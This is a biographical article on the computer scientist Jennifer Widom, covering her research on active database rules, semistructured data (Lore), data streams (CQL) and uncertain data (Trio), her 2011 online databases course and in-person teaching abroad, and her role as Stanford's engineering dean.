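# Jennifer Widom: database research, Stanford engineering and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review

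## From music to databases: Indiana, Cornell and IBM, to 1993

Jennifer Widom is an American computer scientist who studies databases, particularly the kinds of data that ordinary database software handled badly. She has been dean of Stanford University's School of Engineering since March 2017 and is also the Fletcher Jones Professor in Computer Science and Electrical Engineering there. Since 2023 she has co-chaired the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a regular report that explains new technologies to US policymakers.

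Widom earned her first degree, in music, from the Jacobs School of Music at Indiana University in 1982, according to her web page, *Jennifer Widom*. Women in Data Science's *Math, Computers, & Music* reports that she was on course to become an orchestral trumpet player until a class on computer applications for music changed her plans. She then earned a master's degree in computer science at Indiana, followed by a second master's and a doctorate at Cornell. In a 2015 interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), she said that the class had led her from music to computing, but that she had not otherwise felt any particular connection between the two fields.

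At Cornell she worked under David Gries and finished in 1987 with a thesis entitled *Trace-Based Network Proof Systems: Expressiveness and Completeness*. It deals with networks of programs that run side by side and send one another messages. Testing such a network reveals little, because the programs may run at different speeds each time and the messages may interleave differently. The alternative is to prove properties of the network. A trace is the sequence of messages that the programs exchange, and a trace-based proof system describes each program only by the traces it can produce. For example, if one program doubles every number it receives and passes the result to a second program, which adds one, then one can prove without examining either program's code that each number leaving the pair is twice the corresponding number that entered, plus one. A proof system is expressive if its language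 can state the properties one cares about, and complete if every true statement in that language has a proof.

Widom then joined the research staff of the IBM Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, and changed fields. She told ACM that she really learned about data management there. In much of her work at Almaden, however, she studied a question close to that of her thesis: what one can prove about a collection of small programs that trigger one another.

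### Tables, queries and transactions

The setting for that work was the relational database, which stores data in tables whose columns are fixed in advance. Here is a small one, called emp, with a row for each employee:

| id | manager | salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90 |
| 2 | 3 | 110 |
| 3 | none | 130 |

A query describes the data a user wants, and the database system works out how to find it. SQL is the standard query language. The query `select id from emp where salary > 100` returns the IDs of employees who earn more than 100, which are 2 and 3. It doesn't specify whether to read the table from top to bottom or use an index. The query `select avg(salary) from emp` returns the average salary, 110.

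SQL can also change many rows of data in one statement. For example, `update emp set salary = 0.9 * salary` cuts every employee's pay by 10%. Programs usually group such operations into a transaction, which the database carries out either completely or not at all. The database commits a transaction that succeeds and rolls back one that fails, undoing any changes the transaction had made.

### Rules in the Starburst system

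A database of this kind is passive, since it acts only when a person or program sends it a command. Users often want it to do more, such as warn them when stock runs low or correct an impossible value. *An overview of production rules in database systems* (Hanson and Widom, 1993) describes two ways programmers handled this without help from the database. One was to write a program that checked the data at intervals, which wasted effort if the intervals were short and detected problems too late if they were long. The other was to put the same check in every program that changed the data, which scattered the logic across all of them.

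An active database runs stored rules automatically when its data change. The idea came from expert systems, an older branch of artificial intelligence, where a rule paired a pattern in the data with an action. In most active databases, a rule has three parts. The event is the kind of change that triggers the rule, such as an insertion into a table. The condition is a test the database runs after the event. If the test succeeds, the database carries out the action, which may change further data or roll back the transaction.

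Several groups were building active databases at the time. HiPAC had the richest events, including clock times and sensor readings, though Hanson and Widom note that nobody had fully implemented it. In POSTGRES, even reading data could trigger a rule. Starburst, IBM's prototype relational database at Almaden, had simpler events, which were insertions, deletions and updates on a single table. Starburst stood out because Widom and Finkelstein proposed that its rules should respond to whole sets of changes and make whole sets of changes in return, as SQL does.

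A rule about averages illustrates the reason. Three employees earn 90, 100 and 110, and the rule cuts everyone's pay whenever the average salary goes above 100. A manager swaps the top and bottom salaries with a single statement, `update emp set salary = 200 - salary`, which leaves the average at 100. But if the rule ran after each row, it would cut everyone's pay partway through the statement, when the first change had made the salaries 110, 100 and 110.

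*Implementing Set-Oriented Production Rules as an Extension to Starburst*, by Widom, Cochrane and Lindsay, describes a rule system that avoids this by holding all rules back until the transaction is ready to commit. Starburst already had a feature that could call a procedure after every change to a row. The rule system uses this feature only to log changes, then works out the transaction's net effect from the log. Several updates to one row count as a single update. A row inserted and then updated counts as an insertion of the updated row, a row updated and then deleted counts only as a deletion, and a row inserted and then deleted does not count at all. A rule's condition and action can refer to these net changes as if they were ordinary tables, with names such as "inserted" and "old-updated".

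Now for a full example, in lightly simplified Starburst notation:

```
create rule pay-limit on emp
when updated(salary)
if (select avg(salary) from emp) > 100
then update emp set salary = 0.9 * salary
```

Suppose a transaction raises employee 3 from 100 to 130, which leaves the salaries at 90, 110 and 130. When the transaction is ready to commit, its net effect includes a salary update, so the event has occurred. The average is 110, so the condition holds, and the action reduces the salaries to 81, 99 and 117. That action also updates salaries, so it triggers the rule again. The average is now 99, so the condition fails. No other rule is waiting, and the transaction commits.

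The 1991 Starburst paper contains a similar rule that tests individual salaries instead of the average. If any inserted or updated salary exceeds 100, the rule cuts every salary above 100 by 10% and sets the pay of newly inserted employees to 50. On the same three salaries, it fires three times. The top salary falls from 130 to 117, then to 105.3, then to 94.77, while the middle one drops to 99 at the first firing and stays there. The best-paid employee ends up earning less than the colleague who started 20 below, which suggests that the effects of even one short rule can be hard to predict.

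### Whether the rules stop

The difficulty grows with the number of rules, and Widom met it early, in work with the Italian database researcher Stefano Ceri. Their 1990 paper, *Deriving Production Rules for Constraint Maintenance*, set out a way to generate rules from constraints, which are statements about what the data must always satisfy. Their test case was a database for designing electricity networks, where one constraint required every wire to lie inside a tube. The system worked out which changes could break the constraint, such as adding a wire or deleting a tube, and used them to write the event and condition of a rule. A person supplied the repair, which in this case was to delete any wire whose tube had gone and give every other bare wire a new tube of a default type. But the default type might be wrong for the wires in it, which would break another constraint and trigger another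 rule, and so on.

To check whether such a chain could go on for ever, Ceri and Widom proposed drawing a graph with a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first rule's action included an operation listed in the second rule's event. A loop in the graph meant that endless triggering might be possible, and a person would then examine it. The electricity rules produced several loops, and all but two were clearly harmless. In those two cases endless triggering was possible, which Ceri and Widom had not noticed when they wrote the rules.

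Alexander Aiken, Widom and Joseph Hellerstein developed the analysis for Starburst in a 1992 paper, *Behavior of Database Production Rules*. If the arrows form no loop, the rules must stop, because every chain of triggering moves forward through the graph and eventually runs out of rules. Rules can also stop when there is a loop, as the pay rule shows. Its action updates salaries and its event is an update to salaries, so an arrow loops from the rule back to itself. The rule still always stops, because each firing multiplies the average by 0.9. A starting average of *A* becomes 0.9ⁿ × *A* after *n* firings, which eventually falls to 100 or below. This takes one firing from 110 and 22 from 1,000.

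The 1990 version left out arrows from a rule to itself because, once a rule had fired, only changes made after its own action could trigger it again. The pay rule would therefore fire once and stop, even if the average were still too high. In Starburst as Widom, Cochrane and Lindsay built it, a rule's own changes can trigger it again, so the arrow is needed.

The main complaint about the 1992 method was that it raised too many false alarms. Lee and Ling (1999), in *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, point out that it ignores the rules' conditions and so cannot recognise many sets of rules that obviously stop. Some caution is unavoidable, since no procedure can decide correctly for every set of rules whether it will stop, but Widom herself thought the method could be improved. *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, which Baralis and Widom published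 in 1994 after work that began partly at IBM, gives the example of a bank with two rules. One sets the interest rate to zero on any account with a balance under 500. The other raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change the rate, so the older method draws arrows in both directions and reports a loop. The newer method checks the first rule's action against the second rule's condition. A rate that has just been set to zero cannot lie between 1% and 2%, so the newer method removes the arrow from the first rule to the second, which also removes the loop.

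This does not help with the pay rule, however, because its arrow is accurate. If the average starts at 130, one cut brings it to 117 and the rule fires again, so drawing the arrows more carefully cannot remove the loop. Debray and Hickey observe in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that rules which repeat until the data satisfy some condition arise naturally, and that looking for loops cannot show that they stop. Lee and Ling dealt with some of these cases by proving that a loop can run at most a certain number of times. That method does not work here, because the number of pay cuts depends on the starting average.

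### Whether the order matters

When a transaction triggers two rules at once, the database has to run one of them first, and the order can change the result. For example, a second rule, added to the pay rule, might reduce any salary above 120 to 120. If the 10% cut runs first, salaries of 90, 110 and 130 become 81, 99 and 117, and the second rule changes nothing. If the ceiling runs first, they become 90, 110 and 120. The average is then about 106.7, so the cut still applies, and the final salaries are 81, 99 and 108. Employee 3 ends up with 9 less than in the first case, though perhaps nobody chose the order deliberately.

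Researchers call a set of rules confluent if the final data are the same whatever order the rules run in. Checking every order on every possible database is impossible, so the analysis works with pairs. Two rules commute if running them in either order leaves the same data and the same rules still waiting to run. Baralis and Widom show that if every pair commutes, the whole set is confluent. Two rules are certain to commute if neither rule's action can affect the other's condition or change what the other's action does. The two salary rules fail this test, since cutting pay by 10% can bring a salary under the ceiling before the ceiling rule runs. The 1992 paper also covered observable determinism, the property that the order of the rules cannot change what a user sees while they are running.

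Where order did matter, Starburst let the programmer specify which rules a given rule preceded or followed. In one example, Widom and colleagues pair their salary-cutting rule with one that rolls back the whole transaction if any new or updated salary exceeds 150. The rollback rule has to run first. If someone raised a salary to 160 and the cutting rule ran first, it would lower the salary to 144, the net effect would contain no salary above 150, and the transaction would not be rolled back.

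*Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes a 1995 remark by Aiken, Hellerstein and Widom that without such tools, rule processing "can become a nightmare" for the programmer. By then, Hanson and Widom had already found some rule features in Oracle, Sybase, Ingres and other commercial products, along with proposals to add more general ones to the SQL standard. Widom and Ceri's book on the subject, *Active Database Systems*, came out in 1996.

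Widom left IBM to join the Stanford faculty in 1993. Many years later, she told ACM that her father, a professor, had often talked about what a wonderful career it was, so when the chance of a post at Stanford came after five years at IBM, "I jumped." She has since advised start-ups but never founded one. She said that whenever she began to try the start-up world, she found how much she preferred academic life, which gave her more flexibility and more time for family.

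## Research at Stanford on data that did not fit ordinary databases, from 1993

At IBM, Widom had studied what a database does when its data change. At Stanford she turned to data that ordinary databases were poorly suited to hold. Relational databases are built on the assumptions that every row of a table has the same columns, that the data are already there when the query runs, and that every stored value is true. Over the next two decades, Widom and a changing group of colleagues and doctoral students dropped these assumptions one at a time, building a working system each time to explore the consequences.

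### Semistructured data

The work began with the problem of combining information from many sources. *Object Exchange Across Heterogeneous Information Sources* (Papakonstantinou, Garcia-Molina and Widom, 1995) describes a stockbroker who follows IBM and needs its product announcements, the share-price ticker, news articles and a database of past dividends. Such sources appear and disappear, and many hold semistructured data, which have some structure but no fixed layout that every item must follow.

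Their Object Exchange Model attaches a label to every value. A temperature, for example, has the label "temperature-in-Fahrenheit", the type "integer" and the value 80. Objects can contain other objects, and nobody has to declare the possible labels in advance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admitted that labelled values were an old idea, already familiar from email headers. They added nested objects and a query language, and used the idea to exchange data between unlike systems. They did not try to standardize labels across sources. If two companies use "person-name" to mean different things, the program that receives the data has to resolve the difference.

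Lore, short for Lightweight Object Repository, was a database system for data of this kind. Jason McHugh, Serge Abiteboul, Roy Goldman, Dallan Quass and Widom presented it in *Lore* (1997). Its query language was Lorel, which Abiteboul, Quass and colleagues, in *The Lorel Query Language for Semistructured Data* (1997), illustrate with a restaurant guide compiled from newspapers, guidebooks and personal web pages. Here are two of its entries, slightly shortened:

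```
restaurant
  name       "Chef Chu"
  address
    street   "El Camino Real"
    city     "Palo Alto"
    zipcode  92310
restaurant
  name       "Saigon"
  address    "Mountain View"
  address    "Menlo Park"
  zipcode    "92310"
  price      "cheap"
```

These two would sit badly in one table. Chef Chu has a single address split into parts, while Saigon has two addresses, each a single string. Chef Chu's postcode is a number inside the address, and Saigon's is a piece of text outside it. In Lorel, one query finds both restaurants:

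```
select Guide.restaurant.name
where Guide.restaurant(.address)?.zipcode = 92310
```

The dots follow labels down from the top of the guide. The question mark makes the address step optional, so Lorel checks for a postcode both inside the address and directly under the restaurant. It also converts the text "92310" to a number before comparing. If the address step were required, the query would return only Chef Chu. Saigon's addresses have no postcode inside them, so they would fail the test without causing an error, as they would in SQL. Wildcards let a user search for "cheap" under any label, without knowing whether the guide records it as a price, a category or part of a description.

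This tolerance has a drawback, because a query with a misspelt label also runs without an error and simply finds nothing. Lore later gained a warning system for such cases, but users still needed some way to learn which labels existed. Goldman and Widom (1997), in *DataGuides*, proposed a summary that the system draws up from the data. For the two restaurants it looks like this:

```
restaurant
  name
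  address
    street
    city
    zipcode
  zipcode
  price
```

A DataGuide lists each path of labels found in the data once, and no other paths. Ten thousand restaurants like these two would have the same DataGuide. The system derives this layout from the data and revises it when the data change.

The summary can also speed up queries. Goldman and Widom imagine a database of 10,000 researchers with 100 publications each, where only one publication in the whole database is available in a format called Troff. A system without information about the structure would have to examine a million publications to find it. But if each entry in the DataGuide also lists the objects that its path reaches, the system can follow four labels straight to the file.

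Those lists are why a DataGuide can grow very large. If the data form a tree, only one path leads to each object, so each object is on one list and the DataGuide is never bigger than the data. In a graph, several paths can lead to the same object. Suppose restaurant A names B as nearby, and B names C. The path `restaurant` reaches A, B and C, `restaurant.nearby` reaches B and C, and `restaurant.nearby.nearby` reaches C. Each distinct group needs its own entry. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, which is about a thousand for ten objects and a million for twenty.

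DataGuides for real data stayed far below this limit in Goldman and Widom's tests. A tree of 3,095 objects taken from a sports website had a DataGuide of 75 objects. A database about Stanford's own database researchers, a graph with many loops, had 947 objects and a DataGuide of 138. Both databases were small, however. When Goldman and Widom generated deep artificial graphs with many links back to earlier levels, some DataGuides were larger than the data. They knew of no way to tell in advance which graphs would cause trouble. Their fallback was to summarise only the first few levels.

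In autumn 1996 Lore ran only part of Lorel, and it maintained indexes that its query processor could not yet use. By 2000 it had more than 150,000 lines of code and could recover from crashes and choose between several ways of running a query. By then the web also had XML, a text format in which authors mark up data with tags of their own choosing. XML closely resembled the data Lore already stored, but in *From Semistructured Data to XML*, Goldman, McHugh and Widom (1999) found differences large enough to require changes to both the data model and the language. For example, XML distinguishes between an element's attributes and the elements nested inside it, so Lorel gained a way to request only one or the other.

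### Data streams

Lore was still designed for data that were stored before anyone queried them. A data stream, such as sensor readings or network traffic, keeps arriving. Users often want a continuous query, which keeps updating its answer as new data come in. Widom and Shivnath Babu published a paper on such queries in 2001. The STREAM project developed around the subject and also included Arvind Arasu, Brian Babcock, Mayur Datar, Rajeev Motwani and others.

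Replacing a table's name with a stream's name in ordinary SQL is not enough to make a query's meaning clear. Arasu, Babu and Widom show why in *The CQL Continuous Query Language* (2006), using a three-line query that looks up the prices of the last five items sold. It is unclear whether the answer is a table or a stream, and what happens to it if an item's price changes while that item is still among the last five.

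Their language, CQL, settles such questions by distinguishing streams from tables. A stream is a collection of items with timestamps. A table has definite contents at every instant, which can change over time. A window turns a stream into a table by selecting its recent items. Ordinary SQL then queries the table's contents at each instant, and another operator can turn the result back into a stream. So the answer to the query about prices is a table, and a new price appears in it immediately.

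Suppose a sensor reports temperatures of 20, 26 and 22 at seconds 1, 3 and 7, and a user wants the average over a five-second window:

```
select Istream(avg(temp))
from Readings [Range 5 Seconds]
```

At time *t*, the window contains every reading with a timestamp from *t* − 5 to *t*, including both ends.

| Second | Readings in the window | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20, 26 | 23 |
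| 7 | 26, 22 | 24 |
| 9 | 22 | 22 |

At second 7 the window reaches back to second 2, so the reading of 20 has dropped out. In the last row, the average changes at second 9 even though no new reading arrives, because the 26 from second 3 has become too old. The operator Istream sends out each row when it first appears in the table, which here produces 20, 23, 24 and 22. Another operator, Rstream, sends the whole table at every instant, so it would repeat 20 at second 2 and 23 at seconds 4, 5 and 6. Dstream sends each row as it disappears.

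Converting streams to tables and back let the group reuse decades of work on the meaning and optimisation of SQL. This made some queries clumsy, since even a simple filter on a stream needs three operators, but CQL fills in the usual ones by default. For a harder test, Arasu and colleagues used a simplified version of Linear Road, a benchmark based on an imaginary system of toll motorways. Each car reports its position and speed every 30 seconds. A one-mile stretch counts as congested if the average speed there over the last five minutes is below 40 miles per hour, and the toll for entering it depends on how many cars are on it at that moment. Six short CQL queries, which build on one another, calculate the tolls.

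The definitions assume that the system can determine when it has received everything up to a given time. Over a real network, a reading from second 3 might arrive after the system has output an average for second 7. STREAM handled this with heartbeats, which are timestamped messages that indicate that no more data with the same or an earlier timestamp will arrive. If readings can be up to two seconds late, the system must wait until second 9 to safely give the answer for second 7. CQL was also less expressive than some existing languages for data ordered in time, which Arasu and colleagues accepted in return for easier efficient implementation.

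### Uncertainty and lineage

In *Trio* (2005), Widom proposed a database that would not assume stored data are true. It would manage data together with their accuracy and their lineage, the record of which source data produced a result. Neither subject was new, but *Trio* gave a reason to handle the two together. Researchers had been writing about uncertain databases for more than twenty years, though Widom, in slides for a later talk also entitled *Trio*, described most of the early work as theoretical. She had already studied lineage in data warehouses, where she and Yingwei Cui traced summary rows back to their sources.

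The talk's example was a database for solving crimes. Amy, a witness, saw one car, which was either a Honda or a Toyota. Billy drives a Honda and Jimmy drives a Toyota. A query that matches the cars seen with the cars driven finds two possible suspects. If the database records only that each of them may or may not be a suspect, it allows four answers: Billy, Jimmy, both or neither. The last two are impossible because Amy saw exactly one car.

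A single row that reads "Billy or Jimmy" would solve the problem in this case. It stops working once Hank, who also drives a Honda, joins the database. The possible answers are now Billy and Hank together, or Jimmy alone. Rows that vary independently cannot express this, whatever alternatives one writes in them. Lineage can:

| Suspect | Derived from |
|---|---|
| Billy | Amy saw a Honda; Billy drives a Honda |
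| Hank | Amy saw a Honda; Hank drives a Honda |
| Jimmy | Amy saw a Toyota; Jimmy drives a Toyota |

A suspect belongs to a possible answer exactly when everything in the right-hand column holds. Amy's two alternatives exclude each other, so no possible answer contains both Billy and Jimmy, and Billy and Hank always appear together. Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues (2006) proved in *ULDBs* that rows with alternatives, marks for rows that may be absent, and lineage are together enough to represent any finite set of possible databases. The first two cannot represent every such set without lineage.

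The same record let Trio calculate probabilities correctly. Suppose Amy is 60% sure of the Honda and 40% sure of the Toyota. Billy is then a suspect with probability 0.6 and Jimmy with probability 0.4. A system that treated the two as independent would give a probability of 0.24 that both are suspects, when the right figure is zero. Earlier probabilistic databases calculated probabilities while running a query, which limited the order in which they could carry out its steps. Trio could carry out the steps in any order and calculate the probabilities afterwards from the lineage, if someone asked for them.

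Lineage becomes more complicated as queries build on one another. If two witnesses independently point to Billy and the system merges the duplicate rows, his lineage has to record that one sighting *or* the other holds. Subtracting one table from another introduces "not", and after several queries a row's lineage can be a long logical formula. Widom's slides give a fast method for checking whether a particular row appears in some possible answer. The same question about a whole table is NP-hard, according to the slides, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case. Trio did not assess how reliable a witness was, so the confidence figures in the original data had to come from somewhere else. Widom told her audience that the project was "not about machine learning or probabilistic reasoning", but about storing and querying large amounts of uncertain data.

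*Trio-One* (Mutsuzaki, Theobald and colleagues, 2007) describes the first prototype, which ran on top of a conventional database system. The prototype stored the alternatives and the lineage in ordinary tables and translated each Trio query into SQL. Widom called this approach "surprisingly easy and complete, reasonably efficient". In *New system accounts for uncertainty of data and sourcing* (2006), which introduced Trio to Stanford readers, Orenstein suggested that it could be used to track wildlife, improve online comparison shopping and fight crime.

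### Other projects and working methods

Widom also worked on several smaller projects. WHIPS built and maintained data warehouses, which gather copies of data from several sources so that users can query them in one place. SimRank, which she and Glen Jeh published in 2002, measures how similar two objects in a network are. It assumes that objects are similar if similar objects point to them. In 2012 she, Aditya Parameswaran, Hyunjung Park and others presented Deco, a system that answered database queries by asking people online for facts the database lacked.

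The groups often let outsiders try their software. By 1996 anyone could send queries to a Lore server with sample databases, and the DataGuide interface was open to the public on the web. By 2000 people could download Lore for Linux and Solaris, and those who needed the source code could request it (Goldman, McHugh and Widom, 2000, *Lore*). The STREAM group kept a public collection of example applications with their queries in CQL. Widom's stated aim for Trio was a complete open-source system "that people want to use".

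The commercial influence of this work is harder to document than that of active databases. In 2000 the Lore team predicted that any future standard for querying XML would borrow heavily from Lorel and two rival languages, XQL and XML-QL, but the team had a stake in Lorel's success. There is slightly better evidence for the work on streams. *Jennifer Widom's Publications* lists *Towards a Streaming SQL Standard*, a 2008 paper she wrote with nine others for the industrial track of a major database conference. The paper shows that she took part in an effort to standardise languages for querying streams, but not that any company adopted CQL.

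In an earlier set of slides, also entitled *Trio*, Widom offered a "Formula for a Database Research Project". Traditional database systems are highly sensitive to their basic assumptions, so a researcher who adds "a twist or two" has to reconsider many aspects of how they work. Lore, STREAM and Trio all fit this formula. In the later Trio slides, Widom added that the data model should be the simplest extension of the relational model that is expressive enough, and that the language should be a simple extension of SQL. Widom also noted that applications had not been ready for uncertain databases when researchers first proposed them, and asked whether they were ready now.

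In the interview *Jennifer Widom Speaks Out on Luck, What Constitutes Success*, Winslett (2006) asked Widom about when to leave a research topic, among other subjects. Widom seems to have changed topics fairly regularly. Most of her work on Lore dates from the second half of the 1990s, most of her papers on streams from 2001 to 2005, and most of those on uncertain data from 2005 to 2010. She began working on crowdsourcing in 2011.

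### Research honours

Stanford University lists a Guggenheim Fellowship for Widom in 2000–01. In 2005 the ACM made her a fellow "for contributions to active and semi-structured database systems", which covers her work at IBM as well as Lore. The National Academy of Engineering elected her a member the same year. In 2007 she received the Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award, named after the inventor of the relational model, from SIGMOD, the ACM's group for data management. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her a member in 2009. The ACM chose her as its Athena Lecturer for 2015–16, an award for women in computing research, for her "pioneering foundations, architecture, and applications of database systems".

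## Teaching, the online course and the deanship, 2009 to 2026

Many students know Widom from her textbooks, which ACM described as widely used. *A First Course in Database Systems*, which she wrote with her Stanford colleague Jeffrey Ullman, explains how to design and query a database. *Database System Implementation* (2000), written with Ullman and Hector Garcia-Molina, explains how to build the software that runs one. Widom's publication list includes a Chinese translation of the second book.

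Widom's web page lists her as chair of Stanford's computer science department from 2009 to 2014. Midway through her time as chair, she taught a course that had more students than the entire university.

### The 2011 databases course

Widom's online course grew out of an attempt to improve teaching on campus. She told ACM that she was already preparing materials for a flipped version of her introductory class, in which students would watch lectures at home and use class time for exercises and discussion. When the idea of free public courses came up, she "thought about it a little and then leaped", and the work became "all-consuming".

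Three Stanford courses opened to the public on the same day in autumn 2011. Such courses, free to join and open to anyone, soon became known as massive open online courses, or MOOCs. Widom and Andrew Ng, who taught the machine learning course, wrote a history of the three for Hollands and Tirthali's *MOOCs* (2014), a study from Columbia University's Teachers College. Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig taught artificial intelligence on a platform that grew into the company Udacity. The other two ran on software that Ng built with four students and that grew into Coursera.

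Widom planned the videos to be short from the start. Stanford teachers had earlier tried recording ordinary lectures and cutting them into pieces of five to ten minutes, but this nearly always worked less well for learners than planning each piece separately. Questions appeared during the videos. Chen (2012), who finished the course, counts these questions among its best features in *Experiment in learning*, because a tired viewer could find out within minutes that he had stopped following.

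For the exercises, students typed a query into a web page, which ran it on test data and immediately reported whether the result was right. The reliability of such automatic marking depends on the test data. Suppose an exercise asks for everyone who earns more than 100, and the test table contains salaries of 90, 110 and 130. The correct condition, `salary > 100`, returns two rows, but the incorrect `salary > 90` returns the same two, so a check on this table alone would accept both. Students could resubmit as often as they liked, because the aim was for them to keep trying until they got it right. The quizzes changed their questions between attempts to discourage guessing, an idea from Gradiance, an earlier system of Ullman's.

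A forum replaced office hours. Students in a class of 100 can read everything their classmates write, but with 100,000 students the same questions come up repeatedly, so learners voted posts up or down and the most useful ones rose to the top.

The course centred on SQL but also covered XML and triggers, which is the commercial name for the kind of rules Widom had studied at IBM. Fearnley, in *Learn Open Source Database Tools from Stanford for Free*, praised its breadth and its use of free software. Chen was less happy that it taught SQL constructs that none of the recommended database systems supported, and wanted more worked examples on database design theory.

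The two also disagreed about the deadlines and the exams. Fearnley, who had already completed 11 free online video courses, said the deadlines provided focus. Chen, who spent a stressful December catching up, thought they fell so long after the lectures that people put the work off. Fearnley found the multiple-choice exams very challenging, while Chen found them somewhat simplistic. In a blog post quoted by Fox (2012) in *Apprehensive, but inspired by Jennifer Widom’s blog*, Widom wrote that setting exams at the right level was one of the hardest parts of the project, and that with 60,000 students "not one tiny flaw or ambiguity goes unnoticed".

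### How many people finished

Fearnley reports that 91,000 people enrolled and 6,513, or about 7%, earned a "Statement of Accomplishment", a term Stanford had settled on after much internal debate about whether to offer certificates. In Hollands and Tirthali, Widom and Ng put sign-ups at about 100,000 or more for each of the three courses and completions of the databases course at around 7,000. According to the description of a 2020 podcast with Widom, more than 100,000 enrolled. The figure of 60,000 in her blog post is harder to reconcile with these, unless it excludes people who signed up and never started.

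Completion rates at the institutions that Hollands and Tirthali studied ranged from about 3% to 15%, so 7% was ordinary. These rates depend heavily on who signs up. When MIT first offered an online mechanics course in spring 2012, 67 of 2,500 people completed it (3%). That summer MIT aimed its advertising at teachers, and 117 of 800 completed it (15%). The rate rose fivefold, although the number of people who finished less than doubled. Pritchard, who taught the course, preferred to count only people who attempted at least half of the second assignment, and 75% of them earned a certificate.

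Dropping out can mean very little, as Chen's own experience shows. He signed up for all three Stanford courses, finished databases, and left artificial intelligence after a week or two because he was not enjoying it and did not expect it to be useful. He counts as a success in databases and a failure in artificial intelligence, though he seems to have got what he wanted from both decisions. Finishing a course does not prove mastery either. Chen passed databases on about four hours a week but admitted that he never fully understood some of the design theory.

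Still, some people left because they were stuck. Stanford News (2015) reported that John Mitchell, Candace Thille and Mitchell Stevens, three Stanford professors closely involved in online teaching, were disappointed. They said that many learners lacked the academic background for university-level courses, and that teachers could watch them struggle but could not help. Most MOOC students had turned out to be college-educated men from industrialised countries. If the purpose is to reach people who have no access to good teaching, who enrolls matters more than the completion rate, because a course could miss those people even if every student finished it.

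Widom's teaching ratings at Stanford rose when she first taught the flipped class, according to Stanford Magazine's *Homework for Professors* (2012). In Vanderbilt University's *Flipped Classes*, an instructor who used her materials in a flipped database course at another university also reports higher ratings. Higher ratings suggest that students liked a course more, but not necessarily that they learned more. Some Stanford students told the magazine that flipped courses in general left them with too many videos, quizzes and deadlines to track.

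Widom offered the full course again in 2013 and 2014, according to Class Central's *Databases*, and then split it into smaller self-study courses. By March 2020 it had become five courses on edX, one of them on semistructured data. Widom's *Professional Biography* gives totals by 2018 of about a million sign-ups, eight million video views and 30,000 statements of completion. The statements of completion equal about 3% of sign-ups, but the sign-ups include people who used the self-study version, some of whom may have wanted only one topic.

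She called it "one of the most exciting single things I've done in my career". By 2015 she had noticed a change in students' attitudes. She told ACM that people around the world had felt in 2011 that the three free courses were an unbelievable gift, and "now they almost take MOOCs for granted!"

### Teaching in person abroad

Early in 2016 Widom spoke at a conference in India that also drew about a thousand local undergraduates. Many had taken her online course, and their excitement gave her an idea for her upcoming sabbatical year. She later explained that she wanted to spend it affecting people directly, rather than joining another university's research group or writing a book. Her experience with travel and the online course suggested that the best way was to go and teach people in person.

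She called the result a "massively open in-person course", or MOIC. It was free and lasted half a day to a week. She taught it in places where students wanted to learn about data but had nobody to teach it in such detail. The more advanced parts required one earlier programming class. Widom designed the material to work with 500 or even 1,000 people in the room, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Professor Jennifer Widom embarks on an international teaching odyssey* (2016). She also ran smaller workshops on design thinking, a method of solving problems in groups, and led discussions about women in technology.

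De La Salle University's *Updates on Data Science Workshop* describes a four-day version that she taught to 200 people in Manila in September 2024. The first day covered spreadsheets and how charts can mislead. The second covered SQL and Tableau, a program for drawing interactive charts. On the third day, participants wrote Python programs and tried basic machine learning. The last day covered data mining, networks, and the difference between correlation and causation. One participant particularly remembered the biased bar charts.

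The number of countries depends on the date:

- In October 2016 Widom had booked colleges in 19 countries, but had so far taught in only three: Sri Lanka, Colombia and Bhutan.
- In February 2017, when Stanford appointed her dean, its announcement gave a figure of 15 for the sabbatical.
- In March 2018 the abstract for a lecture, University of Waterloo's *DLS • Jennifer Widom • Magic Moments in Research and Teaching* (2018), gave 17. This agrees with her own later account of the sabbatical.
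- In August 2023 Stanford Engineering's *Lessons learned* counted 28 visits to 24 countries.

She taught in South Africa and Rwanda the following month, and in Bangladesh and the Philippines in 2024.

In *From MOOCs to MOICs*, a December 2023 essay, Widom wrote that technology had been indispensable for reaching students across the world and had been valuable again in the pandemic. But online courses have very low retention, she wrote, and she thought teaching in person has benefits that nothing online can reproduce. During the pandemic she gave virtual short courses at some universities where she had previously taught in person, and she said they reminded her of the advantages of being there.

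A course in Mongolia in June 2023 supports her point about retention. Free courses usually lose people, so she persuaded the organisers to overbook. More than 160 people came to a room for 150, and all stayed for five full days. Two-thirds were women, which had never happened on her travels before. But people who arrange to spend a week in a classroom are probably more committed than people who enrol online with a click, so the students may account for some of the difference in retention. Widom bases her case on her experience of both formats rather than on a comparison of how much students learned.

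In-person teaching also reaches far fewer people. If all 28 visits had drawn as many students as the class in Mongolia, the total would be about 4,500. More people than that completed the online course in ten weeks in 2011, even though most of those who enrolled did not finish.

Widom also concluded from the journeys that there was a "growing parity of technological knowledge" among countries. Wherever she went, she found eager students and improving infrastructure. But her evidence comes from universities able to host such a course, which may exclude the places furthest behind.

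### Dean of engineering

Widom was the school's senior associate dean for faculty and academic affairs from 2014 to 2016. In that post, she and Arun Majumdar led a long-range planning exercise called SOE-Future. The dean at the time, Persis Drell, became provost, Stanford's chief academic officer, in February 2017. Later that month Drell chose Widom to succeed her, and Widom cut short her travels to start as the school's tenth dean on 13 March.

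When Widom was named dean, the school had about 5,300 students, more than 240 faculty members and nine departments, according to Stanford News' *Computer scientist Jennifer Widom named dean of Stanford School of Engineering*. Her long-term goal was for every Stanford professor, in any field, to feel lucky that the university had a top engineering school. She also wanted engineering undergraduates to have time for other subjects, and did not like to see them "pigeon-holed or bogged down". She connected this with her own "pretty non-linear career path" in The Stanford Daily's *Widom named dean of School of Engineering* (2017). She also told the newspaper that she wanted students from other fields to be able to take engineering courses fairly easily, and that much work remained on gender and ethnic gaps.

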